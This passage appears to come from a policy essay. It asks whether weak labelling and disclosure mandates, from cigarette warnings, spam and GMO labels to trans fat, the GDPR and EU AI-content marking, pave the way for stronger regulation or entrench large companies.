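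There is a strong argument that the 1965 Act mainly protected the tobacco industry. The FTC had a stricter rule ready, and Congress replaced it with a vaguer warning that did not have to appear in advertisements. One of the Act's two stated purposes was to protect the national economy from "diverse, nonuniform, and confusing" regulations on labelling and advertising. Courts were still striking down state rules under the permanent bar on state regulation that followed in 1969 more than thirty years after it passed. The bar also deprived smokers of an important argument in court.

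But the Act can also be seen as a first step, largely because its bar on advertising rules was temporary. Congress had to revisit cigarette advertising in 1969, when two federal agencies and several states were ready to act if it did nothing. Supporters of stricter rules therefore did not have to persuade Congress to reopen the subject, and they had a much stronger bargaining position than they would have had under a permanent bar. Within six years of passing the Act, which required no warnings in advertising, Congress voted to take cigarette commercials off the air.

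Both arguments are partly right, because they concern different clauses. The temporary clause on advertising led Congress to revisit the law, while the permanent clause on packs prevented any agency or state from improving the warning for 44 years. Congress itself improved the warning twice in that time, and in 1984 it did so without an expiring clause to prompt it. Growing evidence about smoking might therefore have led to a new law around 1970 anyway. The time limit probably brought that law sooner and gave regulators more bargaining power, but it is hard to say how much.

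We also don't know how the FTC's rule would have fared without the Act. The companies could have challenged it in court, and a long case might have left packs without a warning for some years. The 1965 Act did put a warning on every pack quickly, but it also kept the FTC from finding out whether its rule would survive.

### The spam law and the missing label

Congress intervened even earlier in the development of state laws on spam, or unsolicited commercial email. The Senate passed the original version of the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 by 97–0, and the Act took effect on January 1, 2004. Figliola (2006), in *Spam*, describes it as an "opt-out" law, under which companies may email anyone until that person asks them to stop. Companies must give a working return address, avoid deceptive subject lines and identify the message as an advertisement. The Act does not specify how or where the message must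 be identified as an advertisement.

Thirty-seven states already had laws affecting commercial email. California's was among the strictest because, like the European Union's rules, it required companies to get consent before emailing people ("opt-in"). The federal Act overrode state laws aimed specifically at commercial email, except for provisions that prohibited falsity or deception. States kept their general laws on fraud, trespass, contracts and computer crime. This override has no expiry date and is still in force nearly 23 years later.

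The Act also ended state labelling requirements. Twenty states had passed laws requiring a label in the subject line of some or all commercial emails, usually "ADV" for advertisement, so that people could filter or delete them unread. Fourteen of these laws dated only from 2003. The Act required a national label only for sexually explicit messages. For other commercial email, it asked the FTC either to plan a label or to explain why it shouldn't. A representative of the Consumer Federation of America told the FTC that her group had originally wanted an opt-in rule and, having lost, thought a label was the least Congress could do.

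The FTC's *Subject Line Labeling As a Weapon Against Spam* (2005) advised against a compulsory label. The commission reasoned that honest marketers would add the label but spammers, who were already breaking other laws, would not. A filter that removed labelled messages would then delete the honest advertisements and let the fraudulent ones through. A missing label would not help investigators either, since their main difficulty was identifying the sender. Missouri had brought two cases under its spam law but could not serve legal papers on the defendants. California was the only state with a labelling rule to win a case under its general spam law, and the penalty was $2 million.

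The FTC also cited limited evidence from places that had tried labels. In a study published in April 2003, only 2% of the emails examined had an "ADV" label, but just five states had labelling laws in effect at the time. Several states told the commission that the federal Act had overridden their laws before they could bring a case. South Korea, which required a label in 2001, provided a better test. When senders began writing "A*D*V*" to get past filters, it made such alterations illegal. Spam did not decrease, so it then also required an "@" sign in the subject line.

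The commission voted 4–1 to submit its advice, according to the FTC. The dissenter, Jon Leibowitz, agreed that a label would do little about fraud. But he thought Congress had intended it mainly to help people manage advertisements from legitimate companies. He thought it could be a "modest tool" for sorting or deleting them. Pamela Jones Harbour, who voted with the majority, shared some of his concern for people who did not want any advertising, but thought existing filters gave them adequate tools.

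Leibowitz and the majority judged the label against different aims. It was technically weak against fraud, for the same reason that a watermark is weak against someone who rewords the text, but it might have worked fairly well for sorting honest advertising. The FTC found in 2005 that 89% of the online retailers it tested stopped sending emails when asked, so such companies would probably have used a label too.

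Filtering reduced the spam people saw much more than labels did. Email providers refused connections from addresses known for spam, blocked messages resembling those customers had reported, and limited how much mail a customer's computer could send in case a spammer had taken it over. AOL announced that its customers reported 75% less spam in their inboxes in 2004, and Microsoft said in June of that year that its filters were blocking 95% of the spam sent to its Hotmail service. These are the companies' own figures, but they measure what reached users, which mattered most to the people complaining.

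According to the filtering company Brightmail, spam grew from 8% of all email in January 2001 to 65% in July 2004, six months after the federal Act took effect. Another company's figures show a fall from 77% in 2004 to 68% in 2005. Inboxes improved even though most email was still spam, which filters can explain but the Act cannot.

The loss of the "ADV" laws therefore probably did little harm. The loss of California's opt-in rule probably mattered more, because the rule would have applied to advertising that people could not stop under federal law until they had received it once. It might have done little about fraud, since 66% of the messages in an FTC sample of 1,000 showed signs of falsity, which states could still prohibit. But if the federal clause had not blocked it, the rule could have given Congress useful evidence on whether Americans and their businesses were better off with opt-in.

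### A scannable label for genetically modified food

In 2014, Vermont passed a law requiring many foods made with genetically modified ingredients to be labelled on the package as produced with genetic engineering. It took effect on July 1, 2016. Later that month, a federal law overrode it and gave the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) two years to write a national standard. Companies did not have to comply with that standard until January 1, 2022. Vermont shoppers therefore had a legal right to a label for about four weeks, then waited more than five years for the federal one.

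The replacement was also weaker because it let manufacturers print a code that shoppers had to scan with a phone, instead of words or a symbol. The code had to appear with the words "Scan here for more food information", which did not mention genetic modification. Congress suspected that codes might not work and ordered a study, from which USDA concluded that shoppers would not have sufficient access to the information under ordinary conditions.

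USDA's *National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard* (2018) nevertheless allowed the codes. The department thought it had no power to remove an option Congress had written into the law, and it added a fourth option, letting shoppers request the information by text message. It also exempted highly refined foods in which tests could not detect modified genetic material, and required companies to use the unfamiliar term "bioengineered". They could add a better-known term such as "GMO", but not use it instead.

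A group of food retailers and campaigners sued USDA in 2020 and won much of their case on appeal. In *Natural Grocers v. Rollins* (Collins, 2025), the federal appeals court in San Francisco ordered the lower court to strike down, from then on, the rules on codes and text messages. The lower court had already held that USDA should have fixed the codes instead of keeping them and adding another option. The appeals court also found that USDA had misread the law when it exempted refined foods, but let the agency keep the word "bioengineered".

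Patel and Luo's commentary, *Natural Grocers v. Rollins*, calls the decision one of the most consequential appeals rulings on the standard. Its practical effect is still uncertain. The lower court must decide whether to strike down the exemption for refined foods while USDA reconsiders it, and the appeals court noted that USDA could use another power to take account of whether modified material is detectable. A June 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, *USDA Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rulemaking Timeline Takes Shape*, reported that the department planned to propose a new rule that summer and finish it by the end of the year.

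The ruling did not give the states back any power. The 2016 law forbids states to require disclosures about bioengineered food that are not identical to the federal ones. It also forbids any state "requirement relating to the labeling of whether a food" is genetically engineered, a term that USDA considers broader than "bioengineered". As Collins explains, the federal definition covers only food altered by certain laboratory techniques for recombining DNA. A commenter on USDA's draft worried that food altered by newer methods, such as gene editing, would fall outside it. USDA has not decided which of these methods the definition covers. If it leaves one out, federal law will not require companies to label food altered by that method, and states will not be able to require it either.

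### Which clauses did the blocking?

Congress's express bars, not the weakness of the labels, stopped the states from passing stronger laws. In *Cipollone* the Supreme Court said that requiring a particular warning "does not automatically preempt a regulatory field". If Congress had required the same mild cigarette warning, opt-out system and scannable code without those bars, states would have had a good chance of keeping their stricter rules. Industry could still have argued that those rules obstructed Congress's aims, but it would have had to overcome the presumption in the states' favour.

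The table lists the clauses that did block stronger rules.

| Clause | Whom it stopped | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| No warnings in cigarette advertising (1965) | FTC and states | Until mid-1969 |
| No other health statements on cigarette packs (1965) | Federal agencies and states | Until 2009 for the FDA, still in force for states |
| No FTC warnings in cigarette advertising (1969) | FTC | Until mid-1971 |
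| No state health rules on cigarette advertising (1969) | States | Still in force, but narrower since 2009 |
| No state rules specific to commercial email, except on deception (2003) | States | Still in force |
| No state labels for genetically engineered food (2016) | States | Still in force |

All three federal laws blocked states from requiring things that the federal laws did not require themselves. The 1965 Act put a warning on packs but barred any requirement for warnings in advertising. CAN-SPAM overrode state rules on consent and subject-line labels without setting national ones. For some genetically engineered foods, the food law's only effect may be to forbid states to require labels. Gaps like these do the most damage to later regulation because they leave people with neither federal nor state protection.

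The clauses with an expiry date ended on schedule. Congress has loosened just two of the others, both for cigarettes, and took 40 years or more to do so. Six clauses are too few to establish a general rule, and Congress may put time limits on bars it already has doubts about. But people who want a stronger rule must get a new law through Congress to lift a permanent bar. If the bar has an expiry date, the industry needs the new law instead, to keep its protection.

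Companies often have a fair argument for a single national rule. Congress noted in the CAN-SPAM Act that an email address does not show where its owner lives, so an honest business could not easily tell which state's law applied. Food manufacturers would also have had trouble printing different packages for different states. But a national rule can be strict, and the need for uniformity is not a reason for Congress to forbid states to act where it has set no rule.

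The weak label may still have contributed indirectly, by making the bar on state laws easier to pass. Congress can defend a bar more easily when it can say that it has dealt with the problem itself, and a legislator who would never vote for the bar alone might accept it in exchange for a label. The timing in all three cases fits this explanation, since Congress acted shortly before or after stricter rules took effect. However, we would expect the same timing if Congress simply wanted to prevent a patchwork of state laws, and only evidence of how the legislators bargained could show which motive mattered more.

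## When have labels led to stronger rules?

Trans fat in the United States is the clearest example of a label that preceded a ban. The federal government required food companies to disclose it from 2006 and decided in 2015 to remove its main source from food. Unlike the cigarette laws, the labelling rule left cities and states free to restrict trans fat, and several did.

### From a label to a ban on trans fat

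Manufacturers make partially hydrogenated oil by adding hydrogen to vegetable oil. This makes the oil firmer but also creates trans fat, which raises "bad" cholesterol, lowers "good" cholesterol and increases the risk of heart disease. In 2003 the FDA required companies to list the amount of trans fat on packaged foods. The rule didn't limit that amount, and companies could list zero for a food with less than 0.5 grams per serving, so a person who ate several servings might consume a fair amount without knowing it.

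Many companies changed their recipes anyway. In its 2015 order in the Federal Register, the FDA estimated that the average American's daily intake of trans fat from these oils fell from 4.6 grams in 2003 to 1.3 grams in 2010 and 1.0 gram in 2012, and it credited the label with a significant reduction. *Trends in Trans Fatty Acids Reformulations of US Supermarket and Brand-Name Foods* (Otite, Jacobson and colleagues, 2013) followed 270 products that had at least 0.5 grams of trans fat per serving in 2007. By 2011, 178 had less than before, and 146 of those had fallen below 0.5 grams, although half of the 146 still contained the oils.

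The federal trans fat label did not cover restaurant meals. New York City first asked its restaurants to stop using trans fat voluntarily. Few complied, so the city imposed a limit of 0.5 grams per serving, the same cut-off as the federal label. It also made restaurants keep the labels of the fats they bought so inspectors could check them. *Potential of trans fats policies to reduce socioeconomic inequalities in mortality* reports that trans fat per serving at major fast-food chains fell by 83%, while saturated fat rose much less. Other places followed, and in 2009 one state enacted a limit and legislators proposed limits in 13 others, according to *Trans Fatty Acid Intakes and Food Sources in the U.S. Population*.

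In 2015 the FDA decided that experts no longer generally recognised partially hydrogenated oils as safe, so companies needed its approval to use them. Companies had to stop most uses by June 2018. The FDA's *Final Determination Regarding Partially Hydrogenated Oils (Removing Trans Fat)* allowed a few minor uses for another year and gave companies until January 2021 to clear the last products from distribution.

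### What did the label contribute?

The FDA reused much of the work behind the label when it developed the ban, as we would expect if labelling builds regulatory capacity. It followed its labelling definition of trans fat when deciding which substances to leave out of the ban. Its review of the science started where its 2003 review had ended, and two of its four methods for estimating the effect on heart disease came from its analyses of the labelling rules.

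The label probably made the ban cheaper too. The FDA estimated that removing the remaining oils would cost $6.2 billion over 20 years and bring benefits of $140 billion, though both figures were very uncertain. The cost would presumably have been higher if companies had still been using as much of the oils as in 2003. Some comments asked the FDA to give companies ten years to comply. It gave them three, pointing to changes it had already seen in the market.

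It is harder to tell whether the label weakened resistance, because nobody knows how strongly food companies would have opposed a ban in 2003. The FDA received over 6,000 comments on its plan, most at least partly favourable, but more than 4,500 were form letters. Food companies asked for exemptions and more time, and their trade association petitioned unsuccessfully to keep some uses.

The label's success also gave opponents an argument. Some said people now ate so little trans fat that reducing it further would hardly matter. Others said better labels and consumer education would be enough. We would expect these arguments if a weak measure were crowding out a strong one. The FDA replied that small reductions in risk across a whole population would prevent many heart attacks. Its estimates of the deaths avoided ranged from about 500 to 23,000 a year, depending on the method and on what replaced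 the trans fat.

The law also made the opponents' argument largely irrelevant. The FDA had to decide whether experts agreed that the oils were safe, and it said in the Federal Register that its decision did not rest on how much people were eating. It could not consider how heavily companies relied on the oils either. A legislature weighing the same ban could have decided that the label had done enough.

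The FDA also faced pressures that would have existed without the label. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, petitioned the agency in 2004 to stop treating the oils as safe. Fred Kummerow, a scientist who had studied trans fat for decades, asked for a ban in 2009. He sued the FDA in August 2013 for failing to answer, and the agency announced its tentative decision that November. The evidence of harm had also grown since 2003.

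Countries could limit trans fat without first requiring a label. Denmark limited it in all foods in 2003, according to *Global Surveillance of trans-Fatty Acids*. Companies in the Netherlands and elsewhere in Europe had begun changing their margarines as early as 1995. *Molecular Approaches Reduce Saturates and Eliminate trans Fats in Food Oils* reports that trans fat supplied 1.1% of energy in Western European diets between 1990 and 2010, compared with 2.9% in North America. Canada, however, went from a label to a ban, much as the United States did.

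The label may even have delayed the American ban. The 2004 petition proposed the stronger rule before the label took effect, and the FDA took nine years to reach a tentative answer. The agency estimated people's intake partly to measure the label's effect and partly to help review the petitions, so the label may have given it a reason to wait. The label seems to have made the ban easier to adopt, but not necessarily earlier.

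### The Toxics Release Inventory

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later, the US Congress required manufacturers to report their yearly releases of some 300 toxic chemicals into the air, water and land. The law did not limit these releases. The government publishes the reports, plant by plant, in the Toxics Release Inventory.

Reported releases of the chemicals that stayed on the list throughout fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999. Some of that fall may not have been real, because companies could usually estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and could change their estimation methods. They could also switch to chemicals not on the list. Other environmental laws became stricter in the same years, and Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found from the inventory's data that the threat of new ones also reduced releases.

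The inventory influenced later laws, most clearly in Massachusetts. A 1989 law there drew on the federal list of chemicals and required large users to plan how to use less of them, though it did not require them to carry out the plans. Congress built on the inventory in 1990 by requiring companies to report on recycling and their efforts to prevent pollution.

The inventory may also have helped bring about much stricter limits on air pollution. Its first national figures, published in 1989, showed that industry had released more than two billion pounds of toxic chemicals into the air in a year. In 1990 Congress ordered technology-based standards for 189 air pollutants. The figures were a striking argument for a new clean air law, but Congress also had other reasons to pass one. The Environmental Protection Agency had set standards for only seven pollutants under the old law, and legislators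 were also under pressure to address acid rain and city smog.

### One category, several rules in Chile

Since June 2016, Chile has required packaged foods that exceed set limits for calories, sugar, salt or saturated fat to carry a black octagon with the words "high in" and the name of the nutrient. Schools may not sell foods that exceed these same limits, and companies may not aim advertising for them at children under 14.

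This design spares the government from defining unhealthy food again for every rule, and a stricter limit for the label automatically extends the bans to more foods. Chile tightened its limits in 2018 and 2019, lowering the sugar limit for solid foods from 22.5 grams per 100 grams to 15 and then to 10. Companies gain more by changing a recipe than they would under a label alone, because a product that falls below every limit escapes all the restrictions. But any mistake in the limits affects every rule that depends on them.

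Chile's law is weaker evidence for the stepping-stone view than it may seem. Legislators adopted the label and the main restrictions together, and the government had set the timetable for tightening the limits before the law took effect. The label did not win over anyone who had opposed the bans. But the law does show how to write a label that later legislators can build on. They could apply a tax or a public purchasing rule to the labeled foods without arguing again about which foods belong in that category.

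### Calories and salt

A 2010 US law requires restaurant chains with 20 or more outlets to print calories on their menus. The restaurant industry's main trade association supported it, according to *Progress Evaluation for the Restaurant Industry*, and enforcement began only in May 2018. The law also stopped states and cities from requiring different nutrition labels at these chains, which probably helps explain the industry's support.

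The effect on recipes was modest. *Progress Evaluation for Transnational Restaurant Chains to Reformulate Products and Standardize Portions* describes studies suggesting that chains reduced the calories in new dishes but not in existing ones. Sixteen years after the law passed, there is still no federal limit on calories in restaurant meals. This is unsurprising because everyone needs calories and a safe amount depends on the person. Trans fat, by contrast, came mainly from one type of ingredient, for which companies had substitutes.

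Salt is a closer comparison. American food labels have shown sodium since the 1990s, and the group that petitioned against trans fat in 2004 filed a similar petition on salt in 2005, asking the FDA to reconsider whether salt was generally recognised as safe and to set salt limits for processed foods. Ten years later, the group sued because the agency had neither granted nor refused the request, according to *Legal Regulation of Sodium Consumption to Reduce Chronic Conditions*. In 2021 the FDA set voluntary targets for reducing salt.

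The same agency received similar petitions from the same group about salt and trans fat, which both appeared on labels, but it banned only the main source of trans fat. People need some salt, and food companies cannot simply replace it because they use it for taste and preservation. By contrast, expert panels had advised people to eat as little trans fat as possible. A label seems most likely to lead to a ban when companies can remove the substance at a reasonable cost and experts agree that it has no safe level.

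### What does research on policy sequencing show?

Climate policy researchers have studied more systematically how an early measure can make a later one possible. In *Policy Sequencing toward Decarbonization*, Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017) argue that California and the European Union made strict climate policy easier by first supporting clean technology, which lowered its cost and created companies with an interest in further action. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) concludes that governments should choose their first steps largely for the political support those steps will build.

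Pahle and colleagues describe four barriers that early policies can lower: high costs, opposition from powerful groups, weak institutions, and the fear that other countries will benefit without doing their share. Showing that sequencing worked requires identifying a barrier, explaining how the earlier policy lowered it, and showing that a stricter policy followed as a result. They admit this is very hard to do rigorously. They also warn that an early policy can create new opponents. In Germany, for example, companies that benefited from renewable energy subsidies seem to have resisted replacing those subsidies with a carbon price.

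The trans fat case fits the part of this theory about costs. The part about new supporters applies less well, because labels don't give companies money as subsidies do. Suppliers of replacement oils gained customers, but most food companies gained only the right to list zero trans fat on their packaging. Evidence from clean energy subsidies may therefore make labels look more promising as a first step than they are.

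*Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (2022), the working paper by Linsenmeier and colleagues described earlier, sorted national climate policies into eight types and examined the order in which 15 countries with a carbon price had adopted them. Labels were included in "information and education" policies, which usually came fairly early. Carbon pricing came last in 12 of the 15 countries, and countries newly adopting a carbon price had a wider range of earlier policies than countries without one.

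That result is weaker than it first appears. Five of the 15 countries entered carbon pricing through the same EU scheme, so they did not make five independent decisions. The study left out Finland, Sweden, Norway and Denmark because their data were too incomplete, yet these countries were among the first to tax carbon and might have followed a different order. The link between earlier policies and carbon pricing also shrank when the researchers allowed for differences such as national income. They also note that a government already planning a carbon price might adopt other measures first to prepare for it.

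Case studies can follow the steps more closely. In *Starting low, reaching high?*, Leipprand, Flachsland and Pahle (2020) interviewed 19 experts and studied official documents on the EU's emissions trading scheme and its renewable energy law. The trading scheme began with caps set by national governments and gave away almost all permits for free. They found that earlier stages of both policies helped make later ones stricter. But they chose these policies partly because such sequencing was likely to appear there, so the study is better evidence of how sequencing works than of how often it happens.

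### Swiss voters and the fuel tax

In June 2021, Switzerland held a referendum on a stricter climate law that would have raised the price of fuel. Montfort, Fesenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Policy sequencing can increase public support for ambitious climate policy*, surveyed 1,511 voters around the time of the vote. The researchers randomly varied the carbon taxes in a set of proposals, and each voter rated eight of them from 1 (full opposition) to 5 (full support). Voters also said whether existing policies that reward climate-friendly behaviour had influenced them. The researchers then counted the charging stations for electric cars in each voter's municipality.

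| Voters | Average support with no fuel tax | Average support with highest fuel tax |
|---|---|---|
| Not influenced by earlier policies | 3.04 | 2.66 |
| Influenced by earlier policies | 3.16 | 3.09 |
| No charging stations in the municipality | 3.16 | 2.86 |
| 2.56 charging stations per square kilometre | 2.94 | 2.89 |

People who said that earlier policies had influenced them were much less put off by the tax. The difference was largest among right-wing voters, which counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that left-wing voters like all climate policies. However, the researchers randomised the taxes but not people's experience of earlier policies, so they call their evidence correlational. For example, someone who already wants to drive less may both notice subsidies and tolerate a fuel tax.

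The results for charging stations are weaker. At the highest fuel tax, support was almost the same with and without stations. The tax made less difference in places with many stations mainly because people there were less supportive of proposals that had no fuel tax.

In the referendum, 51.6% voted against the stricter law. The government returned to subsidies, and 59.1% of voters approved that approach in 2023. Years of rewarding climate-friendly behaviour had not produced a majority for the costlier law, though the vote was close enough that the rewards may have increased support for it.

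These results are consistent with the experiments in which a green default reduced support for a carbon tax. People in those experiments were considering a cheap alternative they had never used, whereas the Swiss voters were describing policies they had lived with. The voters who supported higher taxes said those policies had changed their behavior, which few people could say of a label they had never noticed.

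### Which disclosure rules improve?

Most disclosure laws never turn into bans, but some come to require better disclosure. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared disclosure laws on subjects including company accounts, toxic releases and restaurant hygiene. They found that these laws often begin as weak compromises, because the companies that must disclose know what it will cost them, while the people who would benefit are scattered and poorly organised.

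The laws that improved tended to have organised users who kept asking for better information, and some companies that gained from providing it. Financial reporting is the clearest example. Investors and analysts use company accounts every day, sound companies want to distinguish themselves from bad ones, and Congress has repeatedly tightened the rules after scandals. These comparisons can't prove which condition mattered most, because the laws differed in many ways. But they are a reason to look at who uses a label, since a label without regular users has few people to defend or improve it.

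Legislators can also plan for improvement from the start. In *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (2010), Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen looked for US health, safety and environmental programmes that both committed the government to revising its rules and produced the knowledge needed to do so. They found only a few, including the national air quality standards, which the Environmental Protection Agency must review every five years in light of new research.

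Their survey shows that planned revision is rare, but not that it makes rules stricter. A review can also loosen a rule or leave it unchanged, and agencies often miss their review deadlines. But a deadline at least gives campaigners something to enforce. The trans fat label had no review deadline, so a consumer group and Kummerow, who was 98 when he sued, had to get the question reopened.

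## Do weak mandates strengthen the largest companies?

A labelling or consent rule can change which companies do well in a market, and those companies may later help decide whether a stricter rule replaces it. Large companies can gain because compliance often has a fixed cost that small companies find harder to bear, and because they may control the technical standard that everyone has to use. New businesses may also form to sell the means of complying, and defend the requirement because their sales depend on it.

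### The arithmetic of a fixed cost

Suppose a rule costs every company €200,000 a year, whatever its size, and each company earned a profit of 10% of revenue before the rule. These numbers are invented.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Profit before the rule | Profit after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1 million | 20% | €100,000 | Loss of €100,000 |
| €20 million | 1% | €2 million | €1.8 million |
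| €10 billion | 0.002% | €1 billion | €999.8 million |

The smallest company has to raise its prices, find investors or close, while the cost barely affects the largest. Some compliance costs grow with sales. If these added 1% of revenue for every company, the shares in the table would rise to 21%, 2% and about 1%, but the gap between the smallest company and the largest would stay the same.

Compliance usually involves both fixed costs and costs that grow with a company's size. ITPro's *GDPR costs are forcing firms to rethink data strategies* cites survey estimates that complying with the GDPR cost small and medium-sized companies $1.7 million and large ones $70 million. The large companies paid about 41 times as much, but one with 1,000 times the revenue of a small company would still have paid a far smaller share of its revenue.

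A company pays for a watermark whether or not it works, so a technically weak rule can burden small companies as much as an effective one. However, a rule that companies can safely ignore costs them little. *GDPR* (2025), a discussion paper from the French regulator CNIL, notes that critics call the GDPR both expensive and poorly enforced, and argues that both cannot be true in the same country at the same time. That goes too far, because cautious companies may pay the full cost of compliance while careless ones pay nothing.

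### Google's share after the GDPR

Most of the evidence on the GDPR and competition concerns the outside suppliers that websites use to sell advertising, count visitors or host videos. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) scanned 27,303 popular websites up to 14 times between May and December 2018, each time as a visitor from France. In the week after the GDPR began to apply, the average number of suppliers per site fell 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4.

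Sites mostly kept the large suppliers. When a site that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival dropped one of them, it kept Google 98.9% of the time. Google still lost customers, and the share of sites using Google Analytics fell from 78% to 72%. But its rivals lost more, so Google's share of all links between sites and suppliers rose from 28.8% to 31.9%.

Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the companies' market shares. Four companies with 25% each score 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a monopoly scores 10,000. The index rose by 17% in a week across all suppliers, from 146 to 171. It fell by 6% among suppliers other than Google and Facebook, so those two companies account for the increase.

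Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, found a much smaller change. They followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR began to apply until six months afterwards, and their index rose by 1.7%. Google gained in analytics and advertising but lost ground in two markets that it dominated.

| Type of service | Google's share before | Change in percentage points |
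|---|---|---|
| Analytics | 39.4% | +1.4 |
| Advertising | 27.1% | +0.4 |
| Content delivery and programming tools | 70.6% | −0.4 |
| Video and audio players | 75.8% | −1.1 |
| All services | 29.7% | +0.3 |

One reason for the difference is that Peukert and colleagues' main data came from computers in California, so they mostly recorded how sites treated American visitors. Johnson and colleagues recorded how sites would have treated a European visitor, which is the better test of a European law. The two teams also defined market share differently, and Peukert and colleagues adjusted for existing trends.

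Websites had a legal reason to prefer well-known suppliers. Peukert and colleagues point out that a site may share responsibility when a supplier breaks the GDPR, so it had to worry about its suppliers' compliance as well as its own. Large suppliers may also have offered better products. We can't tell from either study which reason mattered more.

### Did the effect last?

By the end of 2018, the overall concentration index in Johnson and colleagues' data had returned to its starting level. Among the main types of service, only advertising, which regulators had watched most closely, was still noticeably more concentrated (by 6.3%). This weakens the claim that the GDPR gave Google a lasting advantage.

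But the recovery is hard to interpret, because neither team had a clean comparison group. The GDPR covers foreign sites that target Europeans, and Peukert and colleagues found that even sites outside its reach changed their behaviour. Websites had also been adding suppliers for years. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (Miller, Lukic and Skiera, 2024) compared 294 publishers inside and outside the law's reach over 32 months. Tracking grew in both groups, but publishers covered by the GDPR had about four fewer trackers each (14.79%) than they would have had without it. The law can therefore have a lasting effect on the number of trackers, and perhaps on concentration too, even if the average returns to its old level.

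Studies of other markets give Google's critics less support. *Before and after GDPR* (2021), a study of trackers in mobile apps, found almost no change in concentration between 2017 and 2020. Its concentration index, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.112 to 0.115, but fell slightly when popular apps were given more weight. Yang (2025), in *Data rule hanging over platform competition*, found that the GDPR reduced concentration among social media companies up to 2020, after which the effect became very weak. CNIL also warns against generalising from online advertising, which depends on personal data far more than most industries do.

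These studies provide even less evidence about cookie banners. The GDPR also made companies limit the data they collect, secure it and answer for their suppliers. Johnson and colleagues found that concentration rose by 25 points both on sites with a consent or cookie-notice tool and on sites without one. In a survey of popular European sites that August, no banner listed the site's suppliers on its first screen, so visitors had little chance to favour familiar names. Concentration seems to have risen because website owners feared large fines under a law they did not fully understand. If so, the increase is better evidence about the effects of severe and uncertain penalties than about the effects of weak technology.

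### The missing apps

A rule can also help established companies by keeping new ones out. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examines 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between July 2016 and October 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new arrivals fell by 47.2%.

They attribute the fall in new apps to fixed costs. A developer launches an app only if it is expected to earn more than it costs to build. The GDPR raised that cost and reduced what developers could earn from users' data, so an app needed more users to be worth launching. New apps did attract more users on average after the GDPR, as one would expect if this explanation were right.

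A response from the University of Oxford (2022) instead attributed the disappearances to Google's own policy. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical requirements, and it then removed more outdated apps than it ever had before. More than 116,000 disappeared in one day, over a month before the GDPR applied. Apple's store was also subject to the GDPR, but it lost only about a tenth of its apps over the following quarters, much as it had before.

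This is a strong objection to blaming the GDPR for the loss of a third of all apps. Google's stricter screening could also explain part of the fall in new apps and the greater use of those that remained. It cannot explain the answers to Janßen and colleagues' survey of 650 German app developers, in which one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had developed. The survey missed developers who had already gone out of business, so it may understate the effect. But neither the survey nor the count of apps shows that large app companies gained what small ones lost.

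### Companies that sell compliance

The GDPR also enlarged the market for ready-made cookie banners. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) found fewer than 20 suppliers before the law applied and 35 by the end of 2019. The early leader, Iubenda, had served more than 40% of the European sites that used such a supplier, but newcomers such as Cookiebot and OneTrust quickly took much of its market share.

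So the requirement produced more competition at first. Google entered in 2020 and reached about 7% of the market in countries covered by the GDPR and 16% among the world's million most popular sites. A company that helps websites obtain consent and also earns money from tracking has two reasons to want banners to survive. Specialist suppliers also benefit from banners, but they were not the main public opponents of the browser signal.

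### Mattel's laboratories

A US law on children's products shows how a large company can obtain easier terms for itself. In 2007 dozens of companies recalled toys because of lead. Six of the recalls, covering more than two million toys, involved Mattel and its subsidiary Fisher-Price. In 2008 Congress set strict limits on lead and some other chemicals in response, and required outside laboratories to test products for children aged 12 and under. The testing rule divided large and small companies much as a marking rule might, although the law was not technically weak.

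A company could use its own laboratory if the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) found that the laboratory protected consumers at least as well as an independent one and had a "firewall" against pressure from management. Claims Journal's *Large Toy Maker Mattel Exempt from U.S. Third-Party Safety Test* (2009) reports that Mattel pushed hard for this exception and spent more than $1 million on lobbying in 2008. In 2009 the CPSC approved seven Mattel laboratories, the first to qualify. It later approved four more company laboratories, including two of Mattel's, so Mattel had nine of the eleven.

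Small makers had to pay outside laboratories from several hundred to many thousands of dollars, depending on the test and the product. A $1,000 test adds $2 to the cost of each toy in a batch of 500, but only a fifth of a cent in a batch of 500,000. Any company could apply for the exception, but to use it a company had to be able to afford its own accredited laboratory. Mattel argued that having testers close to its production lines let it test more than its competitors did. Small makers would have paid the same testing fees if Congress had refused Mattel's request, so the exception explains only part of Mattel's advantage.

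The CPSC and Congress gave small makers relief in stages. In 2009 the CPSC decided that wood, most textile fibres and some other materials did not need lead tests. In August 2011 Congress allowed very small makers to use cheaper ways of showing that they met some of the rules, such as testing products themselves or getting a written assurance from a supplier. CPSC's *Small Batch Manufacturers and Third Party Testing* explains that these makers must still meet every safety limit and use outside laboratories for certain hazards.

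According to the CPSC, to qualify in 2026 a company must have earned no more than $1,480,296 from consumer products in the previous year and made no more than 7,500 units of the product concerned. The agency's 2021 staff review, *Section 610 Rule Review of 16 CFR Part 1107*, reports that about 2,300 businesses registered in 2019, although the testing rule affected tens of thousands of small businesses. Many of the others earned too much to qualify but were still small by the government's usual standards.

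### Who bears the cost of marking AI content?

The EU's marking rules impose similar fixed costs. A company that signs the Code of Practice must generally add both signed metadata and a watermark to its output, and offer a detector, usually for free. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026) warns that authorities are likely to look more closely at companies that decline to sign, and to ask them for detailed comparisons with the Code. A small company must therefore pay either to implement the Code's measures or to justify its own.

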